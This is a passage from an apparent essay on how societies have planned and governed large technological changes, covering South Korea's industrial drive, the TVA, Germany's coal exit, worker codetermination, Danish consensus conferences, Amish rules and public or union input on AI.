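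Scott also chose his cases because they failed, so his book cannot show how often such plans fail. Sewers and mass vaccination relied on standard designs and expert confidence too, and they saved enormous numbers of lives. Scott's own list of high modernists includes Jean Monnet, who planned France's recovery after 1945, and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority.

### South Korea's heavy industry drive

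South Korea is a difficult case for Scott's theory. In January 1973 Park Chung Hee, who had just made himself a dictator under the Yushin constitution, announced a drive to build up heavy and chemical industry. The United States had recently withdrawn about a third of its troops from the country, and Park wanted South Korea to be able to make its own weapons. The government chose six industries, including steel, shipbuilding and electronics, and gave them tax breaks, favourable import rules and cheap loans through banks it controlled.

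The drive started abruptly in 1973 and ended soon after Park's assassination in 1979, so Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, could use newly assembled data to compare the chosen industries with others before, during and after it. The chosen industries expanded more than the others and became more competitive internationally. Industries that bought more from them benefited too, as a machine maker does when it can get better local steel. The gains lasted after the government withdrew its support.

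This is stronger evidence than a list of Korean successes, because it allows for growth that affected all industries. It could still overstate the benefit to the whole economy. If cheap loans for steelmakers left less credit for textile firms, part of the measured difference would come from losses in textiles. Similar policies in Latin America and Africa have often disappointed, and VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* reports that economists still disagree about how much these policies contributed to growth in East Asia.

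Alice Amsden, an economist who studied Korean industry in the 1980s, attributed the difference to discipline. The government subsidised firms but demanded results in return, above all exports. Park chaired a monthly meeting where officials compared exports with their targets. Firms that did well got more credit and licences for new businesses, while those that did badly could lose their support. When the car maker Shinjin got into trouble in the 1970s, for example, a state bank took over its shares, which later went to its rival Daewoo.

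Exports were a useful measure because they were hard to fake. A Korean shipbuilder needed a foreign customer willing to pay for the ship, whereas a Chinese official could report a harvest that didn't exist. But some firms sold abroad at a loss and made up the difference with high prices at home. Lane's study covers the drive as a whole, so it can't show how much of the success came from discipline.

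The government applied a similar test to the programme itself. By the late 1970s inflation was high and some new machinery plants had far too little work. Economic officials argued for cutting back, and in April 1979, six months before Park's death, the government adopted a plan that restrained new investment in heavy industry. The next government forced some of the struggling firms to merge.

South Korea had at least three of Scott's elements. Its planners reduced success to a few numbers, trusted technical experts and faced little legal opposition. Park had suspended the right to strike in 1971, and in 1975 the state hanged eight men for a supposed communist plot. A court cleared them in 2007. Scott could reply that Park let firms work out how to build ships, while Mao's officials told farmers how to plant rice. This difference suggests that simplified targets do less harm when the people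 meeting them can choose the method.

### Why some planners corrected their mistakes

All four governments made serious mistakes, but they differed in how quickly they learned of them and how they responded. Korean officials could see poor results in sales and bank accounts and could recommend a change in policy. Peng lost his post for his warning. When the Soviet census of 1937 found millions fewer people than Stalin had announced, the government suppressed the results and arrested the statisticians responsible.

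Korean planners also had an easier task, because a shipyard can lose money for years before it closes, whereas villagers without grain die within months. The Soviet government moderated its economic policies in the mid-1930s and China's did so after 1960, too late for the people who had starved. A programme that controls the food supply therefore needs either much faster information or a larger reserve. China chose a larger reserve when it lowered its quotas.

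Better information would not have been enough if rulers did not want to prevent the harm. In January 1933, with Ukraine starving, Stalin's government barred peasants there from leaving to look for food. Some historians conclude that the government was using the famine to punish Ukrainians. If so, the deaths there were at least partly deliberate.

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that famines don't occur in democracies with a free press, because newspapers expose them and voters punish governments that do nothing. He contrasts China with India, which has been poor for much of the time since independence in 1947 but has avoided a famine on the scale of China's. Nyerere's Tanzania was neither a full democracy nor a terror state, and it corrected its mistakes slowly. The government abolished farmers' marketing cooperatives in 1976, found that its own agencies did the job badly, and restored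 the cooperatives in 1982.

South Korea shows that a dictatorship can correct some kinds of mistake without elections or a free press. But export figures measured progress towards Park's goals and did not record how the drive harmed factory workers. In August 1979 women who had lost their jobs at a wig factory occupied the opposition party's headquarters in Seoul. Police stormed the building and one of the women died. South Koreans did not win back direct presidential elections until 1987, after weeks of mass protests.

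## Has public planning with local participation worked?

Stalin, Mao, Nyerere and Park could impose their plans because few people could legally oppose them. Elected governments have also planned large technological changes, and some have invited the people affected to share in the decisions. In 1933 the United States created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to bring dams and electric power to a poor farming region. In 2018 Germany appointed a commission to plan its exit from coal.

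### What the TVA built

The Tennessee River drains parts of seven southern states. In the early 1930s income per person in the valley was about half the national average, and floods were common, according to Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance*. Congress set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, to control the floods, make the river navigable and promote the region's economic and social wellbeing. By 1945 it had built 16 hydroelectric dams, as Southern Exposure (1995) reports, and had become the country's largest supplier of electricity. It also built roads, fought malaria and distributed cheap fertiliser.

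David Lilienthal, one of the three original directors and later the chairman, presented all this as democracy at the grass roots. In *Democracy on the March* (1944), he argued that a national agency could modernise a region without ruling it from Washington, as long as it worked through local institutions, and that "the people must participate actively". The best evidence is the electricity cooperatives that carried TVA power to farms. Their customers owned them, and thousands of farmers sometimes attended meetings about how to run them. The TVA also helped to start public libraries on condition that local communities would later take them over.

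Residents could influence how electricity reached their farms, but they had no vote on where the TVA would flood land for its dams. Asterisk describes an agency that chose its staff by rigorous testing, tracked its costs closely and did nearly all its own construction under central control. It built the Douglas Dam in just over a year during the Second World War, despite opposition from Tennessee's senior senator. Asterisk calls Lilienthal's book partly propaganda, because claiming a special bond with local people helped the agency argue against rivals in Washington who wanted to absorb it.

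### Selznick and the farm programme

The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the TVA during the war and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949. He concentrated on the farm programme, which the TVA ran through the valley's state agricultural colleges and their agents in each county. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mainly represented better-off farmers. The colleges gave the new agency political support in a region where many people distrusted the federal government, and in return they gained great influence over the TVA's farm policy.

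Selznick called this co-optation and argued that it could take two forms. In one, members of local committees and associations shared "the burdens of and responsibility for power, rather than power itself" (Selznick, quoted by Loyola University Chicago). In the other, the colleges got real power, but informally, so the public could not easily see it or object to it. Selznick's use of the word is therefore broader than the usual one, in which outside groups lend support but gain no control.

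The arrangement affected what the TVA did. The agency sided with the colleges against other New Deal agencies that tried to help tenants and poor farmers, and it gave the Black agricultural colleges almost no part in the programme. In 1942 it gave up its policy of buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs to keep in public ownership. Selznick attributed this change to the farm interests, while Southern Exposure attributes it to a public outcry and criticism in Congress.

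*Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early years, gives more weight to open conflict and domination than to quiet accommodation. Selznick's evidence also can't show how the TVA would have fared without its allies. Congress might have weakened or abolished the agency if it had challenged the colleges.

### The families who had to move

The TVA acquired about 1.3 million acres between 1933 and 1945 and displaced an estimated 82,000 people. The historian Wayne Moore has a personal stake in the subject of his Southern Exposure article, since the TVA forced his father to sell his farmland in 1942. But some of his most damaging evidence comes from the TVA itself.

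TVA appraisers set a price for each property, and an owner who refused it faced compulsory purchase. Landowners elsewhere could usually have a jury decide what the government owed them, but Congress had exempted the TVA from jury trials. The TVA's own economists estimated that these powers let it buy land for about 60 percent of what a private buyer would have paid. In his journals, Lilienthal called people who contested their offers "greedy swine". Only about 5 percent of properties in the largest projects went to compulsory purchase, because owners soon learned that the agency would not bargain.

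Even owners who got a fair price could have trouble replacing their farms. The TVA often relied on appraisals from the mid-1930s, when land was very cheap. Prices then rose, partly because so many displaced farmers were looking for land in the same counties. Loyola University Chicago's *Displacement* reports that tenants made up almost half of the displaced farmers, and that those in the area flooded by the Norris Dam, the TVA's first, received no payments. The TVA assigned 13 staff and $8,000 to resettlement.

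In *The Socioeconomic Effects of Forced Displacement*, Harris and Van Leeuwen (2025) matched the TVA's files on more than 6,000 displaced families in Alabama to census records and compared the families with other residents of the same counties. Displaced men became more likely to have a job, but the new jobs were mostly unskilled. Displaced families who rented their homes paid higher rent than similar families who had not had to move. The study may understate the harm, because the economists could follow only about a quarter of the displaced people to 1940, and these people tended to be richer and were more often white.

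Black residents had the least say and got the least help. Clayton's 1934 article *The TVA and the Race Problem* accepted the agency's statement that it hired Black workers in proportion to their share of the population and paid them equally. But the TVA would not employ them on the Norris Dam, arguing that separate dormitories would cost too much. It also excluded Black families from Norris, the model town it built nearby, where residents were to receive training in farming and skilled trades. Loyola University Chicago's *New Town of Norris* says many of the people the TVA had displaced could not have afforded a house there anyway. The Progressive's *Displacing Black Farmers in Appalachia* reports that all the relocation workers were white, and that they often moved tenant farmers to land the TVA later took as well.

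Clayton observed that Norris stood on federal land, so the government could have ignored local prejudice there. Most Black people in the region could not vote, so an agency that deferred to local institutions was deferring to white people, which is a serious problem for Lilienthal's theory.

### What the region and the country gained

*Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) gives the best estimate of the TVA's effect on the economy. To estimate how the TVA's 163 counties would have developed without it, the paper compares them with the counties that six similar authorities would have covered. Congress had considered setting up these authorities in other parts of the country, but political infighting stopped the plans. The paper also compares the TVA counties with the rest of the South and with the country as a whole.

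They adjusted for 38 characteristics of each county in 1920 and 1930, such as literacy rate and share of farm workers. As a check, they looked for an "effect" of the TVA between 1900 and 1940, before most of the money arrived, and found none. The results were similar whichever comparison they used.

| Difference in job growth per decade | 1940–1960, with large subsidies | 1960–2000, with little subsidy |
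|---|---|---|
| Farming | 11 to 12 points faster | 13 to 16 points slower |
| Manufacturing | 10 to 12 points faster | About 3 points faster |

The gains in farm jobs depended on the subsidies and disappeared after Congress made the TVA's power system pay for itself in 1959. Factory jobs kept growing faster than elsewhere for another forty years. Over the whole period from 1940, they grew about 6 percentage points faster per decade, which left the valley with roughly 40 percent more factory jobs than it would otherwise have had. Factory wages hardly changed, but families earned more because factories paid better than farms.

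A region can gain at the expense of others, however. Factories become more productive when they are close together, because they can share suppliers and skilled workers. Suppose that productivity rises by 0.2 percent whenever the number of factory workers in a county rises by 1 percent, and that 100 workers move from a county with 10,000 to one with 1,000. The first county loses 1 percent of its workers, so the productivity of those who remain falls by 0.2 percent:

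10,000 × 0.2% = the output of 20 workers

The second county gains 10 percent, so productivity there rises by 2 percent:

1,000 × 2% = the output of 20 workers

Kline and Moretti found that the clustering of factories had the same percentage effect on productivity across American counties, so the Tennessee Valley's gain from clustering was offset by losses elsewhere. The Tennessee Valley Authority's dams, roads and canal did benefit the country as a whole, raising national manufacturing productivity by about 0.3 percent. Kline and Moretti estimate the authority's long-run benefits at $23.8 billion and its costs at $17.3 billion.

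This is good evidence that the investment paid off, although the TVA chose counties partly for their willingness to accept its help, and the study's adjustments may not fully account for that. The study doesn't show that participation helped, because it compares the valley with places that had no TVA. Testing Lilienthal's claim would require a comparison with a similar agency that built the same dams without consulting anyone. Regional averages also obscure the effects on people displaced by the reservoirs. Some counties around the Kentucky Dam lost up to 32 percent of their population in the 1940s.

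### Germany's coal commission

Germany's commission had a more direct role in the main decision. In 2018 coal supplied about 35 percent of the country's electricity. About 20,000 people mined lignite, a soft and especially polluting kind of coal, or worked in the power stations that burned it. Most lived in the Rhineland in the west, or in Lusatia and the Leipzig area in the east. The government had tried to act without a commission in 2015, when it proposed a levy on the oldest coal plants. It dropped the levy after unions and power companies campaigned against it, and instead paid the companies about €1.6 billion to move some plants into a reserve.

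The new commission had 31 members, of whom 28 could vote. They included employers, power companies, unions, environmental groups, scientists and people from the coal regions. The government chose them all and asked them to propose an end date, so they were deciding when and how to stop burning coal rather than whether to stop.

In January 2019, after an all-night session, 27 of the 28 voting members of Germany's coal commission backed a compromise. Coal power would end by 2038 at the latest, and a review in 2032 would consider whether to end it in 2035 instead. The coal regions would get €40 billion over twenty years. Power companies would negotiate compensation for closing plants early, and older workers would get income support until they could draw a pension.

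Hannelore Wodtke cast the only vote against the package. She was a councillor from Welzow in Lusatia, where a mine expansion threatened people's homes. The environmental groups voted for the package but attached a statement that 2038 was too late. They accepted it because it would close some plants quickly, which they might not have achieved by walking out.

### What the government changed

The commission could only advise. After it reported, the government negotiated separately with the coal states and the power companies, and parliament passed the laws in July 2020. The laws kept the 2038 deadline, the €40 billion and the support for workers. They also preserved what remained of Hambach Forest in the Rhineland, a step the commission had called desirable. Protesters had occupied the forest for years, and while the commission was meeting, a court had stopped the power company RWE from clearing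 it.

But the government did not keep to the agreed pace of closures. The commission had wanted lignite plants to close steadily, while the law left many of the largest closures until the end of the 2020s or later. The government also let a new coal plant, Datteln 4, start up in 2020, although the commission had advised against it. Eight former commission members publicly accused the government of breaking the compromise.

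The biggest later change was made without a commission. In October 2022 the federal government, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia and RWE agreed to end lignite power in the Rhineland in 2030, eight years earlier than planned. The agreement spared five villages but not the hamlet of Lützerath, which police cleared of protesters in January 2023. Wodtke's side had also won something outside the commission when, in 2021, the Lusatian mining company dropped its plan to dig up part of Welzow.

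Coal's share of German electricity had fallen to a little over 20 percent by 2024. The coalition that took office in 2025 kept 2038 as the final deadline for the coal exit, a date that matters mainly for the eastern plants. The law scheduled a review for August 2026. State governments control up to €14 billion of the regional funding, and the first of their three funding periods, worth up to €5.5 billion, ends in December 2026. The federal government spends the rest on projects such as railways and research institutes. A large railway repair works opened in the Lusatian city of Cottbus in 2024, but critics complain that other projects, such as nurseries and town squares, will create few lasting jobs.

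### Who got compensation

A transition plan may compensate people who lose from it because they deserve compensation or because they could otherwise block the plan. These are often different people. TVA tenants lost their livelihoods but received nothing, because they had no title to the land and little political influence. Landowners were paid, but the agency set the price. Farmers who lost only their fertile riverside fields could be left with upland plots too poor to support a family, and the TVA took a narrow view of what it owed them.

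In Germany, the lignite companies secured €4.35 billion. Critics argued that rising carbon prices would soon have made many of their plants unprofitable, so taxpayers were paying for closures that would have happened anyway. The European Commission investigated whether the payments were excessive and approved RWE's share of €2.6 billion in 2023. Workers did much better than those in the Tennessee Valley. Those aged 58 or over can receive income support for up to five years, and many others were near enough to retirement that companies could cut jobs by not replacing them.

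The German approach is expensive. Dividing the regional money by the number of lignite jobs gives

€40 billion / 20,000 = €2 million per job

This overstates the cost of protecting one worker, because the money also pays for roads, railways and research that benefit everyone in the region. But a government could not be nearly as generous if a technology displaced people across the whole economy, since a million lost jobs would cost €2 trillion at the same rate.

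| | Tennessee Valley Authority | German coal exit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of participation | Farm programmes, electricity cooperatives and libraries, but not the dams | End date, regional aid and compensation, but not whether to end coal |
| Power over the final decision | The TVA's directors, under powers from Congress | Government and parliament, after talks with states and companies |
| Compensation | Fixed prices for landowners; little or nothing for tenants | Money for companies, older workers and regions |
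| Speed | 16 dams in 12 years | Up to 19 years from the commission's report to the last closure |
| Result | Lasting growth in factory jobs; about 82,000 people displaced | Coal's share of electricity down by more than a third by 2024; regional effects still uncertain |

### How much did participation contribute?

The German levy failed in 2015, but three years later some of the same unions and companies accepted a complete end to coal. This contrast is the best evidence that the commission mattered. Negotiating together let the two sides trade an end date for money and gave each a reason to defend the result to its own members. But the government also offered tens of billions of euros that it had not offered in 2015, and nobody can say how much of the agreement that money could have secured without a commission.

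The fall in coal use is weaker evidence. Coal power dropped sharply in 2019, before the law existed, because carbon permits had become expensive and gas was cheap. Britain, which had no comparable commission, cut coal from about 40 percent of its electricity in 2012 to none by October 2024, mainly by taxing carbon and building wind farms. But Britain had few miners left to object, because it had closed most of its pits after defeating a national strike in 1985. Participation may therefore matter most where the people who stand to lose are still numerous and organised.

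The commission also did not clearly win over the coal regions. Alternative for Germany, a far-right party that opposes the coal exit, took well over a third of the vote in Lusatia in the 2025 federal election. The party was also strong in eastern districts that had no coal, so the result doesn't by itself show that voters rejected the deal.

A lesser-known American programme went further than either of these. *Democratic Planning in Agricultural Policy* (Gilbert, 1996) describes how the US Department of Agriculture began in the late 1930s to involve local farmers in making policy as well as carrying it out. Farmers and experts met in county committees, which were meant to include people beyond the local elites that had dominated earlier schemes. The Farm Bureau saw the committees as a threat to its influence, and Congress ended their funding in 1942. The TVA, which had given the Farm Bureau's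 allies control of its farm programme, survived.

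## Does giving workers and citizens a say change how a technology is adopted?

The farmers' committees that lost their funding in 1942 helped make policy for a whole industry. People can also have a say in the workplace that installs a technology or the community that permits it. The Luddites broke machines partly because they had no legal way to bargain over them. Norwegian metalworkers in the 1970s had a strong, legal union and wanted to influence computer systems before employers installed them.

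### Norway's agreements on computers

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to oppose systems that treated people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor". Its main ally was Kristen Nygaard, research director of the Norwegian Computing Center and co-designer of the programming language Simula, who worried that only owners and employers would benefit from such tools. The union applied for public research money to learn as much about computing as the employers knew. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) describes how the employers' association tried to move the project to an institute it trusted more. The union refused, and work began in January 1971. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes it as the first major Norwegian research project that a union had run without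 employers.

The researchers first intended to study the systems factories used to plan and control production. Nygaard soon realised that shop stewards might never read the reports. In the autumn of 1971 the project's steering committee therefore redefined a "result" as any action by the union that gave its members more influence over computing at work. The researchers wrote a textbook, and union branches at four companies used it to investigate their own workplaces. The branch at Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer, evaluated a new control system, and the branch at a bicycle factory studied plans for a new building. By the time the project ended in 1973, about 120 people had helped write its eight reports.

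In 1974 the tyre maker Viking-Askim wanted a new computer system to control production, and its workers asked Nygaard to help them negotiate. They won what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement, which gave them a right to information and a part in designing, introducing and using such systems. The national confederations of unions and employers signed a similar framework in 1975. It required managers to explain a planned system in plain language, early enough for the union to respond before the decision took effect. It also let workers elect data stewards, representatives who specialised in computer systems, but it gave unions no veto. A 1977 law then required all employers to keep workers informed about planning and control systems, train them, and let them "take part in designing" the systems.

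Later assessments disagree about how much this achieved. Elgsaas and Hegna write that Norwegian employers introduced computers in the 1970s and 1980s mostly without conflict, and they largely credit the unions and the 1977 law. But Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee, and their history does not compare Norway with a country that lacked such agreements. Norway also had very low unemployment in the 1970s, which probably made computers less frightening. In 1994 Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler argued that the Scandinavian projects had done little to change ordinary workplaces. Morten Kyng, who had worked on a similar project in Denmark, replied that Kraft and Bansler had misrepresented its aims. The unions won new rights, but it is much less clear how many computer systems turned out differently as a result.

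One reason for the limited effect is that many companies bought their systems ready-made, so a local union branch could bargain only over how to use them. In 1981 Nordic printing unions tried to change this by joining researchers in a project called UTOPIA, which designed page-layout tools for newspapers. The project helped found the field of participatory design, but few newspapers adopted the tools. Similarly, employees of a company that licenses an AI model today can negotiate over what the model does in their office, but the developer has already trained it.

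### Workers on German company boards

Better evidence on the effects of worker representation comes from Germany, where many companies must give employees seats on the supervisory board, an arrangement called codetermination. This board appoints and monitors the executives and often has to approve large investments. Until August 1994, every stock corporation except some small family-owned ones had to reserve a third of these seats for workers. A reform that month exempted new stock corporations with fewer than about 500 employees but made existing ones keep their worker directors.

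Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared corporations founded in the two years before the reform with those founded in the two years after it. Older companies might pay more simply because they are older. The economists therefore also looked at limited liability companies (LLCs), whose rules did not change, and calculated

effect = (older corporations − newer corporations) − (older LLCs − newer LLCs)

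If age alone raised wages by 1 percent, it would do so in both brackets and cancel out.

Worker directors made no measurable difference to wages. After allowing for differences between employees, the estimated effect on pay ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Worker directors also made little difference to how much employees shared in their company's success. Among the newer corporations, one that produced 10 percent more per worker paid about 0.7 percent more, and the figure was almost the same where workers sat on the board.

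Critics of codetermination have feared for decades that it would discourage investment. Suppose a machine costs *c*, and the owner could resell it for only *r* once it is installed. Workers with bargaining power then demand a share φ of whatever the machine earns above *r*. The owner breaks even only if the machine earns

R = c + (c − r) × φ/(1 − φ)

If a machine costs €100 and can be resold for €40, an owner who keeps all the earnings needs it to earn at least €100. If workers can claim half of what it earns above its resale value, it must earn at least €160, so the owner would turn down a machine that earned €150 even though it was worth buying. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

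The German companies with worker directors did not invest less. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), a summary of an early version of the study, reported that they had 40 to 50 percent more long-term capital. The revised version uses a smaller sample, and its estimates for total fixed assets are still large and positive but too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Only the results for fixed assets per worker are statistically significant, some of them barely. The study is good evidence against a large fall in investment but only weak evidence for a large rise.

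*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviewed studies of individual companies and also found that codetermination has zero or small positive effects on workers and firms, although moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability remain possible. It then looked at countries that reformed their codetermination laws between the 1960s and 2010s and found no effect on the wider economy. The working-paper version offers three explanations: the laws give workers little authority, the countries that pass them already have a lot of informal consultation, and codetermination may interact with unions and collective bargaining.

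A few board seats probably won't win workers a larger share of the gains from AI, and there is little evidence that they would drive away investment. But these results come from boards on which shareholders kept a majority. German works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees within a workplace, have more direct power over technology. An employer needs the council's consent, or a ruling from a conciliation board, to introduce a system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which covers a good deal of workplace AI. The 1994 reform didn't change the councils' powers, so comparing companies on either side of it can't show what those powers achieve.

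### How a Danish consensus conference worked

Workers can bargain because employers need them, but most people affected by a technology lack that leverage. In the mid-1980s Denmark's parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology to assess new technologies and encourage public debate about them. The Board took an American format in which medical experts met to assess treatments, and put ordinary citizens in charge instead. The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* includes the Board's own description of the procedure.

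1. The Board invites about 1,000 randomly selected adults. From those who want to take part, it chooses 14 who differ in age, sex, education, occupation and home region.
2. The panel reads background material and meets for two weekends. Its members write the questions for the conference and help to choose the experts.
3. On the first day of the conference, 12 to 15 experts answer the questions in public.
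4. On the second day the panel and the audience question the experts further. The panel then writes its report in private, looking for wording that everyone can accept.
5. On the third day the panel presents the report. The experts may correct factual errors but can't change its opinions, and the Board sends it to members of parliament.

*The Danish Consensus Conference* (Perko, 2025) explains that participants are supposed to reach agreement through discussion rather than bargaining or a majority vote. The Board held 22 of these conferences between 1987 and 2002, on subjects from air pollution to electronic identity cards.

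Several Danish consensus conferences, in which panels of citizens assessed a technology, came before changes in policy. After the first, on gene technology, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme. After a conference in 1989, it adopted a policy against irradiating food, except for dry spices. The Danish Board of Technology also credits its conferences with a ban on the use of genetic tests in hiring and insurance. But parliament never had to follow a panel's advice, and Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, notes that some conferences had little or no direct effect. It is also hard to isolate a panel's influence when parties and expert committees recommend the same thing. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed Danish members of parliament and concluded that such participation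 should assist official decision-making, not replace it.

Dryzek and Tucker's *Deliberative innovation to different effect* compares conferences on genetically modified food in three countries. Denmark made them part of its normal politics, whereas the French government used its conference to manage an issue, and the American one served mainly as advocacy from outside government. Much of the Danish conferences' influence therefore probably came from the Board's close links with parliament, which another country can't reproduce by copying the five steps.

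Those links did not protect the Board. In November 2011 all the parties in parliament agreed to end its funding as part of a deal to increase research spending. According to the bill to abolish it, the Danish research ministry's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2011), the Board received 10.5 million kroner a year, while the deal raised the research reserve by 300 million. No party valued public participation in technology policy enough to keep paying this fairly small sum. EPTA (2011), a network of European bodies that assess technology for parliaments, protested in an open letter that the Board was a leader in the field. Parliament repealed the Board's founding law in 2012. The organisation carried on as a private foundation and renamed itself Democracy X in 2024, according to EPTA's *Denmark*.

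### How Amish districts decide

Danish panels could only give advice, but Amish communities make rules that members must follow. Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, counts more than 300,000 Amish in nearly 2,200 church districts in the United States and Canada, or about 140 people per district, including children. Each district has its own rules on dress, work and technology. Baptised men and women normally reaffirm the rules twice a year before communion, although only men can be ministers.

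A decision often begins when a member starts using a new device. Neighbours and ministers watch how it affects family and church life, and the district then accepts it, limits it or tells the member to give it up. Many districts limited the telephone by keeping it out of the house and letting several families share one in a hut by the road. People could call a doctor or a customer, but calls did not replace visits or interrupt meals.

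Amish rules on technology need constant revision because people invent ways around them. The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a "black-box phone", a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the mobile network. It draws power from a car's cigarette lighter. One settlement was debating whether to allow it. The website Peaceful Societies, summarising a 2007 study by Jameson Wetmore, gives the example of inverters, which turn battery power into household current and can run a television as well as a useful tool.

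The Amish show that a community can judge a technology by its effects on shared life and then enforce the decision. Their method depends on conditions that few societies meet. Members largely agree on what they want to protect, and they can see for themselves how a device affects their neighbours. People who disagree can move to a more permissive district or leave the church. People raised Amish decide as adults whether to be baptised, and most accept. Being able to leave makes strict rules easier to justify, but members who leave after baptism may be shunned by their families. Most Amish children also finish school at about 14, which limits their prospects outside.

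The Amish are also free of military competition, in Dafoe's terms, because they are protected by a powerful state that uses the technologies they refuse. A whole country could not rely on such protection, and its citizens could not avoid a national AI policy by moving to the next district.

### Public input on AI

Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,094 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

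Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, then favours statements with support in every group. With two groups, its score is roughly

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A contains 80 percent of participants and group B contains the rest. If 90 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B like a statement, it has 76 percent support overall but scores only 0.18. A statement that 70 percent of each group likes has less support overall but scores 0.49. The method therefore protects minorities better than a simple majority vote, but tends to drop the questions on which people are most divided.

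The public's list of principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. Researchers trained one small model on each list. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. This shows that a company can use public opinion to train a working model without making it less capable. The exercise was not binding, however, and Anthropic chose the participants, removed some statements and rewrote others as principles. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution of its commercial models.

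The recommendations of citizens' assemblies on AI have not been binding either. Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends between February and April 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. They wrote recommendations for European AI policy, but the European Parliament approved the EU's main AI law in March, before they had finished. Hendriks found that many consensus conferences outside Denmark also reported after governments had already decided.

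### Union agreements on AI

Union contracts, including these four, are different because they bind the employers who sign them, and an arbitrator or court can enforce them.

| Agreement | Main terms on AI or automation | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild of America and Hollywood studios, 2023 | Studios can't make writers use AI, and must tell them when material they receive came from AI | To May 2026 |
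| Culinary Union and Las Vegas casinos, 2023 | Advance notice of new technology; $2,000 per year of service for workers it displaces | Five years |
| Dockworkers and ports on the US East and Gulf coasts, 2025 | No fully automated equipment | To September 2030 |
| Performers' union SAG-AFTRA and video game companies, 2025 | Consent and payment for digital copies of a performer's voice or likeness | To 2028 |

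Some agreements on AI closely resemble the Norwegian ones. In 2023 Microsoft's game studio ZeniMax promised to tell its union when AI might affect members' work and to bargain on request. Politico's contract with its journalists required 60 days' notice of important AI tools. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by publishing AI-generated material without the required notice and human oversight. The journalists had an enforceable right, which no citizens' panel on AI has had.

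These contracts mostly regulate how employers use AI, not how it is developed. They also depend on bargaining power. The writers won theirs after a 148-day strike, and only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. Workers without a union usually get no notice. Strong unions can also protect their members at the expense of others, as the ban on automated port equipment may do if it raises shipping costs.

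### Four objections

Critics say participation is too slow for AI. Hendriks reports that a consensus conference takes six to eighteen months to prepare, and AI companies now release several models in that time. Online voting is much faster, but participants in Anthropic's exercise cast only about 35 votes each and did not question experts or debate each other. The union contracts address the problem better because they settle the procedure in advance. Each new tool triggers notice and talks within a fixed period, so nobody has to organise a fresh consultation.

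Organisers can also steer the result. In planning cells, a German method in which groups of about 25 citizens discuss a policy, the sponsor usually sets the topics and picks the speakers. At worst, this becomes the co-optation that Selznick described at the Tennessee Valley Authority. Consensus conferences reduce this risk by letting the panel write the questions and help choose the experts. Panels sometimes resist. In New Jersey in the late 1980s, citizens in a planning cell on sewage sludge distrusted the organisers, rejected them and wrote their own report. Unions face a similar problem. Elgsaas and Hegna acknowledge that a small circle of people who had worked together made much of Norway's data policy, though they attribute this to a shortage of experts.

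Ordinary people's lack of expertise is a weaker objection to giving them a say than it seems, because they can get training and advice. Norway trained its data stewards, and since 2021 German law has let works councils call in an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when they have to assess AI. Citizens can also learn a lot from experts who disagree. *Experts on public trial* (Blok 2007) studies a 2003 Danish conference on environmental economics, including the practice of putting a price on nature, at which economists defended their methods against criticism from other experts. Blok argues that the economists did badly with the citizen panel largely because they failed to examine the values behind their work. A panel that can question experts in this way can judge which risks are acceptable. It is less able to estimate how likely an AI system is to escape its developer's control, and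 experts disagree widely about that too.

The hardest objection to answer is that people in other countries have no say. A Belgian panel or a Hollywood contract does nothing for a translator in Kenya whose work an American model replaces. It is possible to consult people across countries. In 2009 the Danish Board of Technology organised meetings on climate policy for about 4,000 citizens in 38 countries, on the same day and using the same questions. In 2023 the AI developer Meta and Stanford University held online discussions about chatbots among some 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Both exercises were advisory. The climate meetings fed into the United Nations summit in Copenhagen that December, where governments failed to agree on a binding treaty.

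## In what ways is advanced AI unlike the earlier cases?

Norwegian unions in the 1970s and Meiji officials a century earlier dealt with technology that already worked elsewhere, whereas the developers of advanced AI have nobody to copy. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman admits that it is "somewhat odd" to look to history for guidance on a radical innovation, because by definition nothing like it has happened before. He looks for historical examples anyway, which is reasonable unless AI is so different that similar actions would no longer have similar results.

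### Borrowing what already works

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron gave the classic account of how late industrialisers catch up in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He thought Karl Marx was only half right that industrial countries show less developed ones their own future. A latecomer could borrow technology that pioneers had spent decades developing, so it could grow faster than they had. But it lacked things that Britain had built up slowly, such as capital and skilled workers, and had to find substitutes.

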